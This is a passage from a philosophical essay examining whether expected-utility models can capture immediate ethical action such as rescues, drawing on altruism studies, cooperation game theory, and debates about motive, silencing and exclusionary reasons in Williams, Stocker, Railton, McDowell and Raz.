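The evidence about rescuers is much weaker. Their estimated discount rate was about half that of ordinary adults, but with only 14 rescuers, the true rate could be far lower or twice as high. The groups with clear results are less relevant to immediate action. Kidney donors, for example, go through medical screening first and have plenty of time to deliberate.

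The task also used imaginary money and exposed nobody to risk, so the results can't show how altruists respond to worse odds. All the altruists had already acted before they took part, and their acts might have changed their answers. The experimenters think this is unlikely, partly because altruists usually say in interviews that there is nothing special about them.

Rhoads, O'Connell and colleagues (2023), in *Neural responses underlying extraordinary altruists' generosity for socially distant others*, used a similar task to test whether altruists give more because they work harder to overcome selfishness. They scanned 77 people, some altruists and the rest matched controls, and found no evidence of this. The groups differed in regions including the amygdala and rostral anterior cingulate cortex, where activity matched the value the discounting formula assigned to the other person's welfare.

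This gives a mentalist some support, because a quantity in the model corresponds to something in the brain. But caring about another person's welfare is coarse-grained in Thoma's sense, so the scans don't show that altruists form attitudes to complete outcomes. The participants also faced choices that the experimenters had set, as in other studies of giving.

### The last apple

A rescuer may also act from a sense of duty. Sen distinguished sympathy, in which another person's suffering makes you feel worse, from commitment, in which you try to stop it because you think it is wrong, even if another act would leave you better off. Strict behavioural theorists define what people prefer as whatever they choose. Sen complained that, under this definition, any consistent person will seem to be maximising their own utility, whether egoist or altruist. Utility need not be the person's own welfare,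 so the model doesn't imply that everyone is selfish, but it still doesn't distinguish commitment from sympathy.

Sen gave a second example, in which the choices themselves seem inconsistent. A dinner guest sees one apple left in the bowl and politely takes nothing. If there had been a second apple, she would have taken the first. No fixed ranking of "this apple" and "nothing" can produce both choices, because adding a second apple would have to reverse the ranking.

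A modeller can get around this by treating "taking the last apple" as a different outcome from "taking one of two apples". Philosophers call writing a morally important feature of an act into its outcome "consequentialising". The subway example already does this, because x is the utility of watching a man die when one could have jumped.

If modellers can redefine outcomes whenever they like, the emptiness problem returns. Suppose the bystander ignores an emergency stop that works 95% of the time. The modeller can treat the bystander saving the man with her own hands as a separate outcome with a higher utility, and her choice no longer counts against the model.

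Sen's guest passes Broome's test of whether it is rational to prefer one outcome to the other, since it is reasonable to care about leaving the last apple for someone else. But a modeller can't learn what it is reasonable to care about from a record of her choices, so a modeller who adopts Broome's test is doing more than redescribing behaviour.

Dreier's limit depends on whether the agent actually has such a preference, which is also a problem for a strict behavioural view. Nobody can offer the guest a choice between this apple as the last one and this apple as one of two, because the bowl holds either one apple or two. The bystander can't choose between watching the man die when she could have jumped and watching him die from behind a locked gate, either. Moscati describes a related objection by several economists, who note that many models rely on preferences between situations the agent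 could never choose between.

A defender of the behavioural interpretation could instead require each new description to predict other choices. If the guest objects to taking the last apple, she should also leave the last slice of cake. If the bystander wants to save the man herself, she should be reluctant to let a closer track worker do it. If she would gladly let the worker save him, the modeller's explanation for why she ignored the stop was wrong.

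The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin accepts that a utility function can represent a coherent person's preferences, but he denies that the person therefore acts in order to maximise utility. He would say that the bystander jumped because the man was in danger, and that jumping has a high utility in the model because she responded to that danger. This objection doesn't stop the model from predicting her choices, but it means that including "a duty fulfilled" in the outcome doesn't by itself show whether she acted from duty. Some motives may not fit into a description of outcomes at all.

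## Models in which not thinking is the better policy

A defender of expected-utility models can compare policies instead of the bystander's individual acts. A policy is a standing rule or disposition that fixes what a person does in each kind of situation, such as "go in at once when someone is drowning" or "stop and think first". If going in at once has the higher expected utility, then according to the theory the better policy is one under which she compares no options when she acts. The defender can then accept premise (2), that immediate ethical action involves no comparison of options. Premise (1) would be false of such a model, because the model ranks policies and doesn't represent her jump as the result of comparing jumping with staying.

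### The value and the cost of thinking

The value of deliberation is the expected gain from a better-informed choice minus the utility lost to the time and effort of thinking. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (2020) gives a general version of this idea, called rational metareasoning. For each way of thinking about a problem, we take the expected utility of the act that looks best afterwards and subtract the utility lost to thinking. A rational agent uses the way with the highest total, which may be not to think at all.

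Suppose a woman on a riverbank sees a man struggling in the water. Rescuing him is worth 100 to her, no rescue is worth 0, and her own death is worth −100. With probability 0.1, the water has a deadly current, and she will die without saving him if she goes in. A little thought would reveal the current. In safe water, she reaches him in time with probability 0.9 if she goes now and 0.6 if she thinks first.

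EU(act now) = 0.9 × 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × (−100) = 71

EU(think first) = 0.9 × 0.6 × 100 + 0.1 × 0 = 54

Thinking first raises expected utility by 0.1 × 100 = 10 because it keeps her out of the deadly water, but the delay reduces it by 0.9 × 0.3 × 100 = 27, so the value of deliberation is −17. If the delay lowered her chance of success only to 0.85, thinking first would yield 0.9 × 0.85 × 100 = 76.5 and would be the better policy. The two policies are equally good when the chance of success after thinking is about 0.79.

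The better policy depends on the danger as well as the delay. With the original delay, thinking first becomes better once the probability of deadly water exceeds 3/13, or about 0.23. So going in at once may be a good policy for rescuing people from shallow rivers but a bad one for rescuing a man lying at the bottom of a tank that could be full of gas.

Thinking also has no value if it can't change what she does. If staying on the bank is unthinkable to her, so that she would go in even after finding that the water was deadly, thinking first would only waste time and yield 54 − 10 = 44.

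### Deciding whether to deliberate

Working out the value of deliberation takes thought too. Suppose the woman does the calculation above on the riverbank, and it takes long enough to lower her chance of success from 0.9 to 0.85. She reaches the right answer and goes straight in. Her expected utility is now 0.9 × 0.85 × 100 − 10 = 66.5, which is 4.5 less than if she had gone in without calculating. So perhaps she should first have considered whether the calculation was worth doing, but that would also have taken time, and so on without end.

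This regress concerns whether anyone could choose the best amount of deliberation, whereas Arpaly and Schroeder's concerns whether a person must deliberate in order to act for a reason. *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning* (2021) studies how an agent should divide its resources between solving a problem and reasoning about how to solve it. Sometimes it is best to devote little or nothing to reasoning about how to solve it. That is plausible for the woman at the riverbank, but she would need to know that she was in one of those situations.

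She might have learned this beforehand. *Learning to select computations* (2017) treats thinking as a series of steps that each take time or effort, and the best policy stops as soon as no further step is worth taking. Someone who had acquired such a policy through practice could follow it without estimating the worth of every step. Evolution could also have supplied the policy. Learning and evolution use time and resources too, but not while the man is drowning. This reply is weaker if the woman, like the Dreyfuses' expert in a new situation, has had no relevant practice.

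Another way to end the regress is to adopt a stopping rule without claiming it is the best one. A swimming instructor might teach, "Look at the water once, then either go in or call for help." The rule is easy to follow, but a theorist who relies on it can no longer say that the rescuer maximised expected utility at every level.

Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, counts the regress among the best-known puzzles about agents with limited time and mental capacity. Some philosophers, Thorstad explains, respond by weakening the demands of rationality. A stopping rule that nobody has optimised fits this approach. Others judge behaviour by whether the deliberation that produced it was rational. If a rescuer didn't deliberate, they would have to judge how she acquired her policy instead.

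Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, observes that in daily life people do stop the regress at some finite point, and asks what makes that rational. The economist Barton Lipman defends the assumption of optimal choice more directly in *How to Decide How to Decide How to* (1991), which lets the regress continue through infinitely many levels and shows that it then yields a model of how the agent perceives all her options, including every way of refining her perceptions. In that model she must choose what she perceives as best, so a theorist can assume optimal choice by a limited agent without contradiction. But this shows only that the theorist's assumptions are consistent, and nobody on a riverbank goes through infinitely many levels.

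The policy reply therefore avoids the regress only if something other than the rescuer's thinking at the time selects the policy. In two game-theoretic models, evolution or learning selects it.

### When thinking takes effort

In Bear and Rand's *Intuition, deliberation, and the evolution of cooperation* (2016), agents meet in pairs and decide whether to cooperate. An agent who cooperates loses c, and her partner gains b. With probability p, the meeting has future consequences, for example because the two will meet again. Otherwise it is one-time and anonymous.

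Adam Bear posted the simulation code online as adambear91, under the title *Code for Bear Rand (2016) PNAS*. With its values of b = 4 and c = 1, an agent receives these payoffs:

| Who cooperates | One-time meeting | Meeting with future consequences |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 3 |
| Only the agent | −1 | 0 |
| Only her partner | 4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

In a one-time meeting, an agent always earns more by refusing to cooperate. When there are future consequences, exploiting a partner brings no lasting gain, so the agent does best by cooperating with a partner who cooperates.

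An agent who relies on intuition can't tell the two kinds of meeting apart, so she responds to both in the same way. If she deliberates, she finds out which kind it is, but her payoff falls by a random amount between 0 and d. A strategy consists of an intuitive response, a response for each kind of meeting after deliberation, and a threshold T, the largest reduction she will accept to deliberate. In the simulation, 88 such strategies compete, and those with higher payoffs tend to spread.

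Bear, Kagan and Rand (2017), in *Co-evolution of cooperation and cognition*, describe the two equilibria of this model. A strategy is an equilibrium here if, when everyone else uses it, an agent would earn less by switching to any other. Never cooperating and never deliberating is an equilibrium for every value of p. The other equilibrium is to cooperate by default, deliberate when it takes little effort, and refuse to cooperate if deliberation shows that the agents will meet only once.

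We can derive the condition for that second equilibrium by comparing defaults. If everyone else cooperates by default, an agent who does the same wastes c in every one-time meeting, which is an average loss of (1 − p) × c. If she refuses by default, she misses out on b − c whenever there are future consequences, which is an average loss of p × (b − c). Cooperating is the better default when

(1 − p) × c < p × (b − c)

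which simplifies to p > c/b. Deliberating lets her avoid the waste in one-time meetings, so it is worth T = c × (1 − p) to her, and she shouldn't pay more than that.

With b = 4 and c = 1, cooperating by default is an equilibrium when p is above 0.25, and natural selection favours it over never cooperating from about p = 0.3. If d is 1, an agent deliberates in one meeting out of five when p is 0.8 (T = 0.2) and in one out of twenty when p is 0.95, because she has less reason to check whether cooperation will benefit her when it usually does.

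These agents still deliberate occasionally, and deliberating only makes them more selfish. Bear and colleagues find conditions under which agents stop deliberating altogether. Suppose deliberation misidentifies the type of meeting one time in ten. At p = 0.8, it then gains an agent an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 1 = 0.18 from one-time meetings, but loses her 0.8 × 0.1 × 3 = 0.24 by making her refuse to cooperate when cooperation would have benefited her. She would be better off not deliberating even if deliberation itself took nothing from her payoff. With these payoffs and this error rate, never deliberating is best whenever p is at least 0.75.

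*Why humans might help strangers* applies similar reasoning to reputation. Someone who wrongly thinks nobody is watching may lose her good reputation, whereas someone who helps unseen loses only what she gave up to help. If being seen as unhelpful is harmful enough, selection may favour people who behave as if someone is usually watching.

The results depend on details of the model. Bear and Rand assumed that every cost of deliberation between 0 and d is equally likely. *A general evolutionary framework for the role of intuition and deliberation* (2017) shows that under other distributions, evolution can produce agents who refuse to cooperate by default but cooperate after deliberating. In Mosleh and Rand's *Population Structure Promotes the Evolution of Intuitive Cooperation and Inhibits Deliberation* (2018), agents interact only with their neighbours in a network. Having fewer neighbours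 makes it easier for intuitive cooperation to evolve and reduces deliberation. But *Coevolution of cognition and cooperation in structured populations under reinforcement learning* (2023) finds that when agents learn from their own results, having fewer partners makes intuitive cooperation harder to establish. So a quick willingness to help can be the better policy, but we can't conclude that evolution or learning had to produce it.

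Rescues also involve much higher stakes than everyday favours. If we multiply b and c by 20 and leave the cost of thinking unchanged, T rises from 0.2 to 4 at p = 0.8. That is more than deliberation ever costs, so the agent should always deliberate. In the evolutionary model, an agent's payoffs include only what happens to her, so the risk that the man drowns while she thinks raises the cost of thinking only if his death would also reduce her payoff. On the riverbank, that risk counted against thinking because the woman's utilities included his life.

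The model could still explain a rescue if a habit of helping, learned when little was at stake, carries over to emergencies. Bear and Rand, in *When Deliberation Isn't Smart*, describe an experiment by Rand and Alex Peysakhovich that supports part of this account. Some participants first played games in which they were likely to meet the same partner again, while others changed partners often. Those who had become used to cooperating were later more generous to anonymous strangers, and the difference was greater among people who tended to rely on intuition. The experiment shows that habits can carry over from one game to another, but the participants risked only money.

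### When thinking costs trust

In the second model, thinking takes no effort, but other people can see it and may trust the thinker less. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking a colleague to proofread a paper. We are impressed if she agrees at once and suspicious if she first asks how long it is.

They model this as an "envelope game" between two players, here called Anna and Ben. In each round, an envelope contains the amount Anna would gain by letting Ben down. She decides whether to look inside, and then whether to help him. Ben sees both decisions and either ends or continues the relationship. If he continues it, there is another round with probability w.

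Anna receives a payoff *a* each round she helps. If she refuses, she receives a larger amount, the temptation, which is low (*L*) with probability *q* and high (*H*) with probability 1 − *q*. Ben gains when she helps and loses when she refuses. Hoffman and colleagues assume that the low temptation is more common, but that a refusal hurts Ben so much that he would rather have no relationship than one with someone who helps only when the temptation is low.

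If Anna always helps and Ben stays, she can expect a/(1 − w) in total. Helping without looking is an equilibrium, with Ben leaving if she looks, when

q × L + (1 − q) × H ≤ a/(1 − w)

If she looks and helps anyway, and Ben leaves only when she refuses, the condition is

H ≤ a/(1 − w)

The conditions differ because someone who looks will sometimes find that the temptation is high, and she will keep helping only if the relationship is worth more than that high temptation. If she doesn't look, the relationship only has to be worth more than the average temptation.

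Suppose a is 1, w is 0.9, L is 2, H is 30 and q is 0.9. The relationship is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 to Anna. The average temptation is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 30 = 4.8, which is less than 10, so helping without looking is an equilibrium. Looking and always helping is not an equilibrium, because the high temptation of 30 exceeds 10. If Ben gains 1 when she helps and loses 20 when she refuses, a partner who helps only at low temptation gives him an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 20 = −1.1 per round, so he does better by leaving.

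The table gives Anna's expected total under two of Ben's strategies. It assumes that if she always refuses, she looks as well.

| What Anna does | Ben leaves if she looks | Ben leaves if she refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Helps without looking | 10 | 10 |
| Looks and always helps | 1 | 10 |
| Looks and helps only if the temptation is low | 3.9 | 20.5 |
| Always refuses | 4.8 | 4.8 |

If Ben cares only about what Anna does, she earns most by looking at how high the temptation is and letting him down when it is high. If he also cares whether she looks, she does best by never looking.

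According to Hoffman and colleagues, Ben has a reason to watch for looking even if Anna never does it, because he benefits from watching as long as there is even a small chance that she will look. They also simulated populations in which more successful strategies spread. Helping without looking can become established, but only if enough partners penalise looking. With the numbers above, about 63% of them would have to do so, since otherwise looking and helping only when temptation is low would do better. There is also an equilibrium in which people always refuse to help and their partners always leave, so trust may never develop.

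The game assumes a continuing relationship, but the bystander will probably never see the man on the track again. Her friends and neighbours, however, may learn how she behaved and decide whether to rely on her. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (2015) instead removes the repetition from the game. Before Player 1 acts, Player 2 sees whether Player 1 looks and decides whether to leave. Someone choosing a partner for a single dangerous climb faces a similar choice.

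Applying the game to rescues raises a more serious problem, because Anna can leave the envelope closed but the bystander can't help seeing the train. For her, "not looking" would have to mean seeing the danger without considering whether it is a reason to stay back. This is close to McDowell's idea of silencing, and it is much harder for other people to observe than whether Anna opens the envelope.

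The model also gives her a reason to avoid only some kinds of thought. Hoffman and colleagues say that we want politicians to consider how many people a war would kill, but not how it would affect their own chances of re-election. Similarly, a rescuer's friends have reason to distrust her if she works out what the man is worth to her, but not if she works out the quickest way to reach him.

### How observers judge hesitation

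If the envelope model describes something real, people should trust those who help without calculating. In 2000, Philip Tetlock and his colleagues reported an experiment about a hospital administrator who could spend a large sum on saving a sick boy or on the hospital's other needs. Participants thought worse of him if he took a long time to decide, even when he then saved the boy. But if he had to choose which of two boys to save, they thought better of him for taking a long time.

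Hoffman and colleagues cite Tetlock's work on such taboo trade-offs in support of their model, but it supports the model only loosely. The administrator would not have kept the money himself, so he was not looking at a temptation of his own. Participants seem to have objected to his comparing a life with money at all. They also approved of slow decisions between two lives, so observers don't reward speed in general. A rescuer who sees two people drowning and takes a moment to decide whom to reach first might earn respect for it.

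In 2013, Clayton Critcher, Yoel Inbar and David Pizarro asked people to judge men who had found lost wallets. Participants thought more highly of a man who returned the wallet immediately than of one who hesitated first. They also thought worse of a man who kept it immediately than of one who kept it after hesitating. Participants took a quick decision as a sign that the man was certain, and therefore that his motives were not mixed.

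Jillian Jordan, Hoffman, Nowak and Rand tested the idea with real money in 2016. Participants could find out what helping would cost them before deciding. They were more likely to help without checking when other people would learn how they had decided. Observers trusted participants who helped without checking more than those who checked and then helped, and those who hadn't checked did prove more trustworthy. This is the closest test of the envelope model, although the stakes were small. It also suggests that some people avoid calculating partly because others are watching, which would make their behaviour less spontaneous than it looks.

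In a review of research on decision time, Evans and Rand (2018) conclude that people judge others by how quickly they cooperate and use this to predict whether they will cooperate. But when people choose at their own pace, the time they take mainly reflects how conflicted they are, not whether they rely on intuition or deliberation. An observer who sees the bystander jump at once can reasonably infer that she was not torn, but she may still have compared her options.

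### Who compares the policies

These models can explain why a disposition to help without stopping to think might be beneficial, but they don't settle how it works in the person who has it. The bystander may have chosen it herself. Frost, who intervened in the London Bridge attack, had taught himself to override his fear. If he considered when he did so whether this was a good way to live, his act resulted partly from an earlier comparison of policies, even if he compared nothing on the bridge. Premise (2) could then be true of what he did on the day, and an expected-utility model could describe his earlier choice.

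If evolution or upbringing gave the bystander her disposition, nobody need have compared policies. The disposition spread or grew stronger because people who helped quickly did better than people who didn't. A modeller can call this a ranking of policies, but the ranking describes payoffs in many past situations, not a process in her mind.

That history could also have produced more than one kind of mind. *Morality as Parfitian-filtered Decision Theory?*, a post on an online forum, discusses a version of a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert, and a being that predicts her behaviour perfectly will rescue her only if she will pay it one cent afterwards. Paying brings her no benefit once she is safe, but only people who would pay are rescued. The post compares natural selection to this being, since parents who didn't care for their children left fewer descendants.

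A traveller who pays might care about the being getting the money, or she might care only about her own welfare but follow a rule that makes her pay. According to the post, she would behave the same way in either case, but the second explanation is preferable because it assumes less. A commenter replies that selection more likely left people with ordinary decision-making and changed what they want, for example by making them dislike breaking promises.

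This disagreement matters for premise (2). If selection gave the bystander a strong concern for strangers, she might still compare jumping with staying and find jumping far better. If it gave her a rule such as "help at once", she might jump without comparing them. The evolutionary argument is compatible with both, so it doesn't establish whether she weighed her options.

We can't infer her policy from a single jump, either. She might always help at once, help at once unless the danger is extreme, or help at once only when the person in danger looks like someone she knows. These policies would have very different payoffs over a lifetime, but all could lead to the same act on the platform.

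The models also don't show that she jumps because her policy benefits her. In the envelope game, her friends even have a reason to hope that she has some other motive. Hoffman and colleagues trace their idea to the biologist Robert Trivers, who argued in 1971 that we should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, because the same calculation may later lead him to cheat. If Anna ignores temptations only because people trust her more for it, she has a reason to start looking at them as soon as she can do so unobserved, so Ben is safer with a friend who never thinks about what she gains from being loyal.

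## Motives that a ranking of outcomes leaves out

A loyal friend and a calculating one may help Ben on the same occasions, at least while he is watching. A model could predict all of those occasions and still omit why each friend helps, which is what matters most to Ben. Philosophers have mostly raised this problem against moral theories, especially those that judge acts by their results. Expected-utility models also rank acts by their possible outcomes, so many of the same arguments apply to them.

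### The drowning wife

In 1970 the philosopher Charles Fried defended the principle that nobody may favour a person simply because of who that person is. He noticed that the principle is awkward when a man can save only one of two drowning people, at no risk to himself, and one of them is his wife. Fried thought it would be absurd to make him flip a coin. To justify choosing her, Fried suggested, as Callcut explains in *Tough Love* (2005), that it was already a matter of chance whose husband was on deck, so saving her is no more unfair than a lottery.

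Bernard Williams replied that the husband needs no such reason. He sees that his wife is drowning, and he saves her. She might have hoped that the thought of her would be enough to move him. He has "one thought too many", in Williams's phrase, if his motive also includes the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations of this kind.

### The hospital visit

*La schizophrénie des théories éthiques contemporaines* (Stocker, 2008), the French translation of Stocker's 1976 paper, describes a patient bored and restless after a long illness. Smith crosses town to visit her yet again, and she thanks him for being such a good friend. He protests that he is only trying to do his duty. She takes this for modesty, but he means it literally. He came because he thought he ought to, or perhaps because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more and would be easier to cheer up.

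Stocker thinks Smith's visit lacks something of moral value because he did not make it for the patient's own sake. If people matter to Smith only as opportunities to do good, anyone he could help as much would serve just as well. Suppose he expects a visit to cheer the patient by 8 units and a stranger down the corridor by 7. He visits the patient, but he would have gone to the stranger if that figure had been 9, whereas a friend would have visited the patient in either case.

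A modeller can represent the friend by counting the patient's 8 units of cheer double, so that the friend goes to the stranger only if the stranger would gain more than 16 units. But if Smith believed that duties to friends count double, he would make the same choices. The weight of 2 measures how strongly each visitor favours the patient, but not whether the motive is affection or duty.

Baker and Maguire, in *The Alienation Objection to Consequentialism*, give another reason why a stronger motive may not be enough. You may be more confident of helping a friend than a stranger because you know your friend's needs better. If the benefit to each would be equal, and your confidence of success is 0.8 with the friend and 0.7 with the stranger, you have a stronger motive to help the friend. But you would help the stranger instead if your confidence with the stranger rose to 0.81, and a friend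 could reasonably hope for more than that.

Baker and Maguire extend the objection to strangers, since compassion and neighbourliness may also require a less calculating response. A man who has fallen onto a subway track can't complain that the bystander who jumped down to save him would have done the same for anyone. But he might mind if she told him she had jumped only because it was the best available way to produce some good.

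### What exactly is wrong with the extra thought?

Woodcock (2010), in *Moral Schizophrenia and the Paradox of Friendship*, points out that the objection is to a particular kind of thought, although Williams's phrase "one thought too many" suggests that the husband should have fewer thoughts. The wife would not mind if her husband also thought about where the lifebelts were.

Stocker's complaint isn't about speed either. According to Woodcock, he says explicitly that spontaneity does not separate acting for a friend's sake from merely promoting the friendship. Smith might have set off as soon as he heard the patient was ill, out of a well-trained sense of duty and without comparing options. Premise (2), the claim that immediate ethical action involves no comparison of options, would then be true of his visit, but false of a visit by a friend who weighed it against a concert and came because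 she missed the patient. So a model could correctly represent whether someone compared options and still misrepresent their motive.

Williams also seems to object to the standing justification, the general account of why the husband acts rightly, whether or not he thinks of it at the time. Smyth (2018), in *Integration and Authority*, considers this objection too strong, because there is nothing absurd about explaining why a loving husband is a good one. Smyth also thinks Williams worried too much about the moment of action, since a moral theory need not require anyone to think about permissibility.

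Smyth's better objection concerns how the justification fits into the husband's life. Some defenders of Kant argue that people have an indirect duty to maintain loving relationships because these help them carry out their other duties. A husband who believed this could save his wife without a thought. But if he later asked himself why it was right to save her, his answer would treat their marriage as a means to doing his duty, which conflicts with how he feels about her.

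How far these objections apply to an expected-utility model depends on how we interpret it. A behavioural interpretation implies nothing about the husband's thoughts. A mentalistic one implies that he has a preference, but the objections don't apply to a preference for his wife's survival. The modeller attributes the extra thought to him only by adding that he saved her *because* doing so had the highest expected utility.

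### A standard for acts and a way of deciding

In *Act-utilitarianism*, Bales (1971) distinguishes an account of what makes acts right from a procedure for deciding what to do. A doctor can judge a diet by its effect on a patient's blood pressure without wanting the patient to think about blood pressure at every meal. Similarly, a theorist can judge the husband's act by its expected utility without asking him to calculate it.

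A utilitarian can add that Smith's way of thinking does harm, since patients don't enjoy learning that someone is visiting them out of duty. However, Crisp (1998), in *Virtue ethics*, notes that this answer may miss the point, because the problem with such a visitor is not that her thinking fails to maximise utility.

Railton (1984) offers a fuller reply in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*. He contrasts two husbands who feel great affection for their wives. John explains his kindness by saying that people should help those they are best placed to help. Juan helps his wife because he loves her, but he would try to change how he acts if he came to believe that it did more harm than good. Concern for the general good limits what Juan does but is not his motive.

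Stocker had already raised doubts about indirect strategies like this. He imagines an egoist who trains himself to care about others because that will bring him more pleasure. To check whether the plan is working, the egoist would need a kind of mental alarm clock that woke him from his affection every so often. Stocker admits that such a life may be possible but thinks it would be divided. Woodcock adds a distinction from Philip Pettit and Geoffrey Brennan. You may be unable to get some benefits by aiming at them, and you may lose others if you even monitor whether you are getting them. Juan avoids the first difficulty because he aims at his wife's happiness, but he avoids the second only if he seldom checks whether he is getting the benefits.

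Cocking and Oakley (1995), in *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, argue that Railton mislocates the problem. The conditions under which someone would end a relationship help determine what kind of relationship it is, so a person who would leave whenever the general good required it is not quite a friend, whatever his day-to-day motives. Callcut makes a related point with a case in which the husband commands the ship. He can save either his wife or a large group of passengers, and duty requires him to save the passengers. Callcut doubts that a man who deeply loves his wife could simply abandon her, or that we should want love to extend only as far as morality permits.

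But even good friends have limits. Woodcock notes that Stocker later accepted conditions much like Railton's, and few people would think less of a friend who refused to help them conceal a killing. A condition also need not be part of the motive. A hospital visitor would perhaps have stayed at home if her own child had been ill, but her child's good health is not her motive for visiting.

Much depends on how easily the condition would make Juan leave. Suppose that his present life has a value of 100 for everyone affected. If he would leave his wife for any life worth 101, it is hard to believe that he loves her. If he would reconsider only when that value fell below 60, he looks like an ordinary husband with a conscience, but he is no longer maximising at each choice. Philosophy, Etc. (2007), a philosophy blog, favours a loose reading of this kind, which lets someone sometimes act less than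 optimally if this doesn't do too much damage overall.

### Putting the motive into the outcome

A modeller could instead consequentialise motives as well, by including them in the outcomes that the model ranks. "The man saved by someone who cared about him" would then be a separate outcome from "the man saved by someone who wanted a medal", and would have a higher utility.

White (2022), in *Action and Production*, argues that such outcomes can't give people their reasons for acting. An official has to award a building contract to one of two architects, Green or Brown. Green is an old friend, but Brown's proposal is slightly better. We might say the official should prefer the outcome "Brown hired purely on merit" to the outcome "Green hired partly out of friendship". But if the official hires Brown in order to bring about the first outcome, that outcome does not occur, because the official's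 motive is to have acted on merit rather than the merit of the proposal itself. Similarly, a bystander who jumps in order to be someone who acts out of concern for the man is thinking about her own character.

The official could work around this by having someone remove the names from the bids. White replies that favouring Green would still be wrong if that were impossible.

White also sees a regress. If the official needs a reason to want to act on merit, we can ask whether the official should act on that reason. The answer would depend on the value of a further outcome that includes this new motive, and so on. White instead holds that the official should want to choose on merit because merit is a good reason for choosing an architect.

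White criticizes a theory of what reasons people have. An observer who only wants to describe the official's conduct can rank motives without asking the official to act on the ranking. The ranking then records that one motive is better than another, but not how either led to the decision.

### Silencing and exclusion

A woman in a $200 coat sees a child drowning in a pond. If spoiling the coat counts as a reason to delay, the child's life easily outweighs it. McDowell thinks that for a virtuous person, the child's danger silences that reason instead of outweighing it, so spoiling the coat is no reason at all to delay.

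McDowell connects silencing with Aristotle's distinction between virtue and self-control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Virtue Ethics* (2003) explains that fully virtuous people do what they should without a struggle, while self-controlled people must overcome a contrary desire. It also says that practically wise people can recognise some features of a situation as the only relevant ones, whereas well-meaning adolescents still see the disadvantage to themselves as competing with the reasons to be kind or honest.

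The woman may still care about her coat. If a passer-by could hold it without causing any delay, she would gladly hand it over, and she may be sorry about it afterwards. Similarly, White's official can properly hope, out of friendship, that Green wins the contract, while giving friendship no place in the decision.

The philosopher Joseph Raz describes a related idea, the exclusionary reason, which is a reason not to act on certain other reasons. White illustrates it with a promise to comment on a colleague's manuscript by the end of the week, which will take time from the promiser's own writing. Suppose the promise has a weight of 5 and the writing a weight of 7. If we simply weigh them, the promiser should break the promise. On Raz's account, the promise also excludes the writing from consideration, so the writing's greater weight doesn't count against keeping the promise. But exclusion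 has limits, and a promise like this would not exclude the need to take a sick child to hospital.

On Raz's account, the time for writing is still a reason when a promise excludes it, but the promiser has a further reason not to act on it. McDowell makes the stronger claim that the coat isn't a reason at all in this situation. A lifeguard who has agreed to put swimmers' safety before his own comfort fits Raz's account well. The woman at the pond has made no agreement, so her case fits McDowell's account better.

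White points out that a theorist who ranks outcomes can copy exclusion by leaving the writing out of the ranking whenever there is a promise. But White thinks this reverses the explanation, since people want to have kept their promises because they see that they have reason to keep them.

### Three attempts to model silencing

To see what silencing would look like in an expected-utility model, suppose the woman can save the child for certain by going straight in, which ruins her coat. Taking the coat off first keeps it dry but adds a small risk, r, that the child will die.

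The simplest approach gives the child's life a very large weight. Let saving the child be worth 1,000,000, the dry coat 200, and each further dollar 1. Going straight in scores 1,000,000, and taking off the coat first scores

(1 − r) × 1,000,000 + 200

so she should go straight in unless r is below 0.0002, or 1 in 5,000. But if someone on the bank offers her $2 million to let the child drown, the model ranks taking the money first. A larger weight only raises the price. The modeller could cap the utility of money at, say, 500,000, and then no bribe would be large enough. Even so, the model counts the dry coat as 200 units in favour of delay. The child's life outweighs those units, whereas if the coat were silenced they would not be there at all.

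Another approach gives the child absolute priority. The woman compares her options by the child's chance of survival and considers the coat only to break a tie. She ranks three outcomes in this order:

1. The child is saved and the coat stays dry.
2. The child is saved and the coat is ruined.
3. The child dies.

The continuity axiom requires some probability p at which she is indifferent between outcome 2 for certain and a gamble that gives outcome 1 with probability p and outcome 3 otherwise.

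| p | Child's chance of survival in the gamble | Child's chance with a ruined coat for certain | What she prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 1 | Ruined coat |
| 0.999999 | 0.999999 | 1 | Ruined coat |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Gamble, since the coat stays dry |

She prefers the ruined coat at every p below 1 and the dry one when p is 1. She is never indifferent, so her preferences violate the axiom.

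Choosing different utilities doesn't help. If outcome 1 has utility 1 and outcome 3 has utility 0, outcome 2 has some utility b, which must be below 1 because she prefers a dry coat to a ruined one. The gamble has expected utility p, so it ranks above outcome 2 whenever p is between b and 1. Even if b is 0.999999, she must accept a 1 in 2 million risk of the child's death to maximize expected utility, just to keep her coat dry. Only b = 1 would rule out every such risk, but then a dry coat would be worth no more to her than a ruined one.

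Absolute priority is coherent. It satisfies the other three axioms of von Neumann and Morgenstern, and the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed in 1954 that a list of utilities, compared in order, can represent such preferences instead of a single number. But hardly anyone ranks outcomes this way. A parent who drives a child to a shop to buy a coat slightly increases the child's risk of dying in an accident. Nearly everything a parent does affects that risk a little, so under absolute priority the coat would almost never matter. The woman at the pond may well make such trips, so silencing can't be the same as absolute priority.

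An ordinary expected-utility model can represent this quite well. If b is 0.9999, she refuses to add a risk of 1 in 1,000 at the pond but accepts a risk of 1 in 10 million on the road. The model would fail only if she also refused to take off her coat at the pond when doing so added the same risk of 1 in 10 million. In that case, the modeller would have to treat a coat kept dry while a child was drowning as a different outcome from a coat bought at a shop.

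The modeller could also remove "take off the coat first" from the list of options. But the model would then represent this woman in the same way as someone whose zip is stuck, so we couldn't use it to explain why she didn't stop to take off her coat when she could have.

Keeping the option and removing the coat from the outcomes would be closer to McDowell's view, because he thinks danger silences considerations, not options. Going straight in then scores 1 and taking off the coat first scores 1 − r, which explains her choice. But this model also makes her indifferent between accepting and refusing when a passer-by offers to hold the coat without delaying her. The modeller therefore needs a way to make the coat count in some situations and not in others.

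### Models built from reasons

Dietrich and List, who defended the mentalistic interpretation of preferences, have also developed models that do this. In *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013) and later work, they describe each option by its properties. Only some of these properties motivate the agent, and which ones do can vary with the context. She ranks the options by their motivating properties and ignores the rest.

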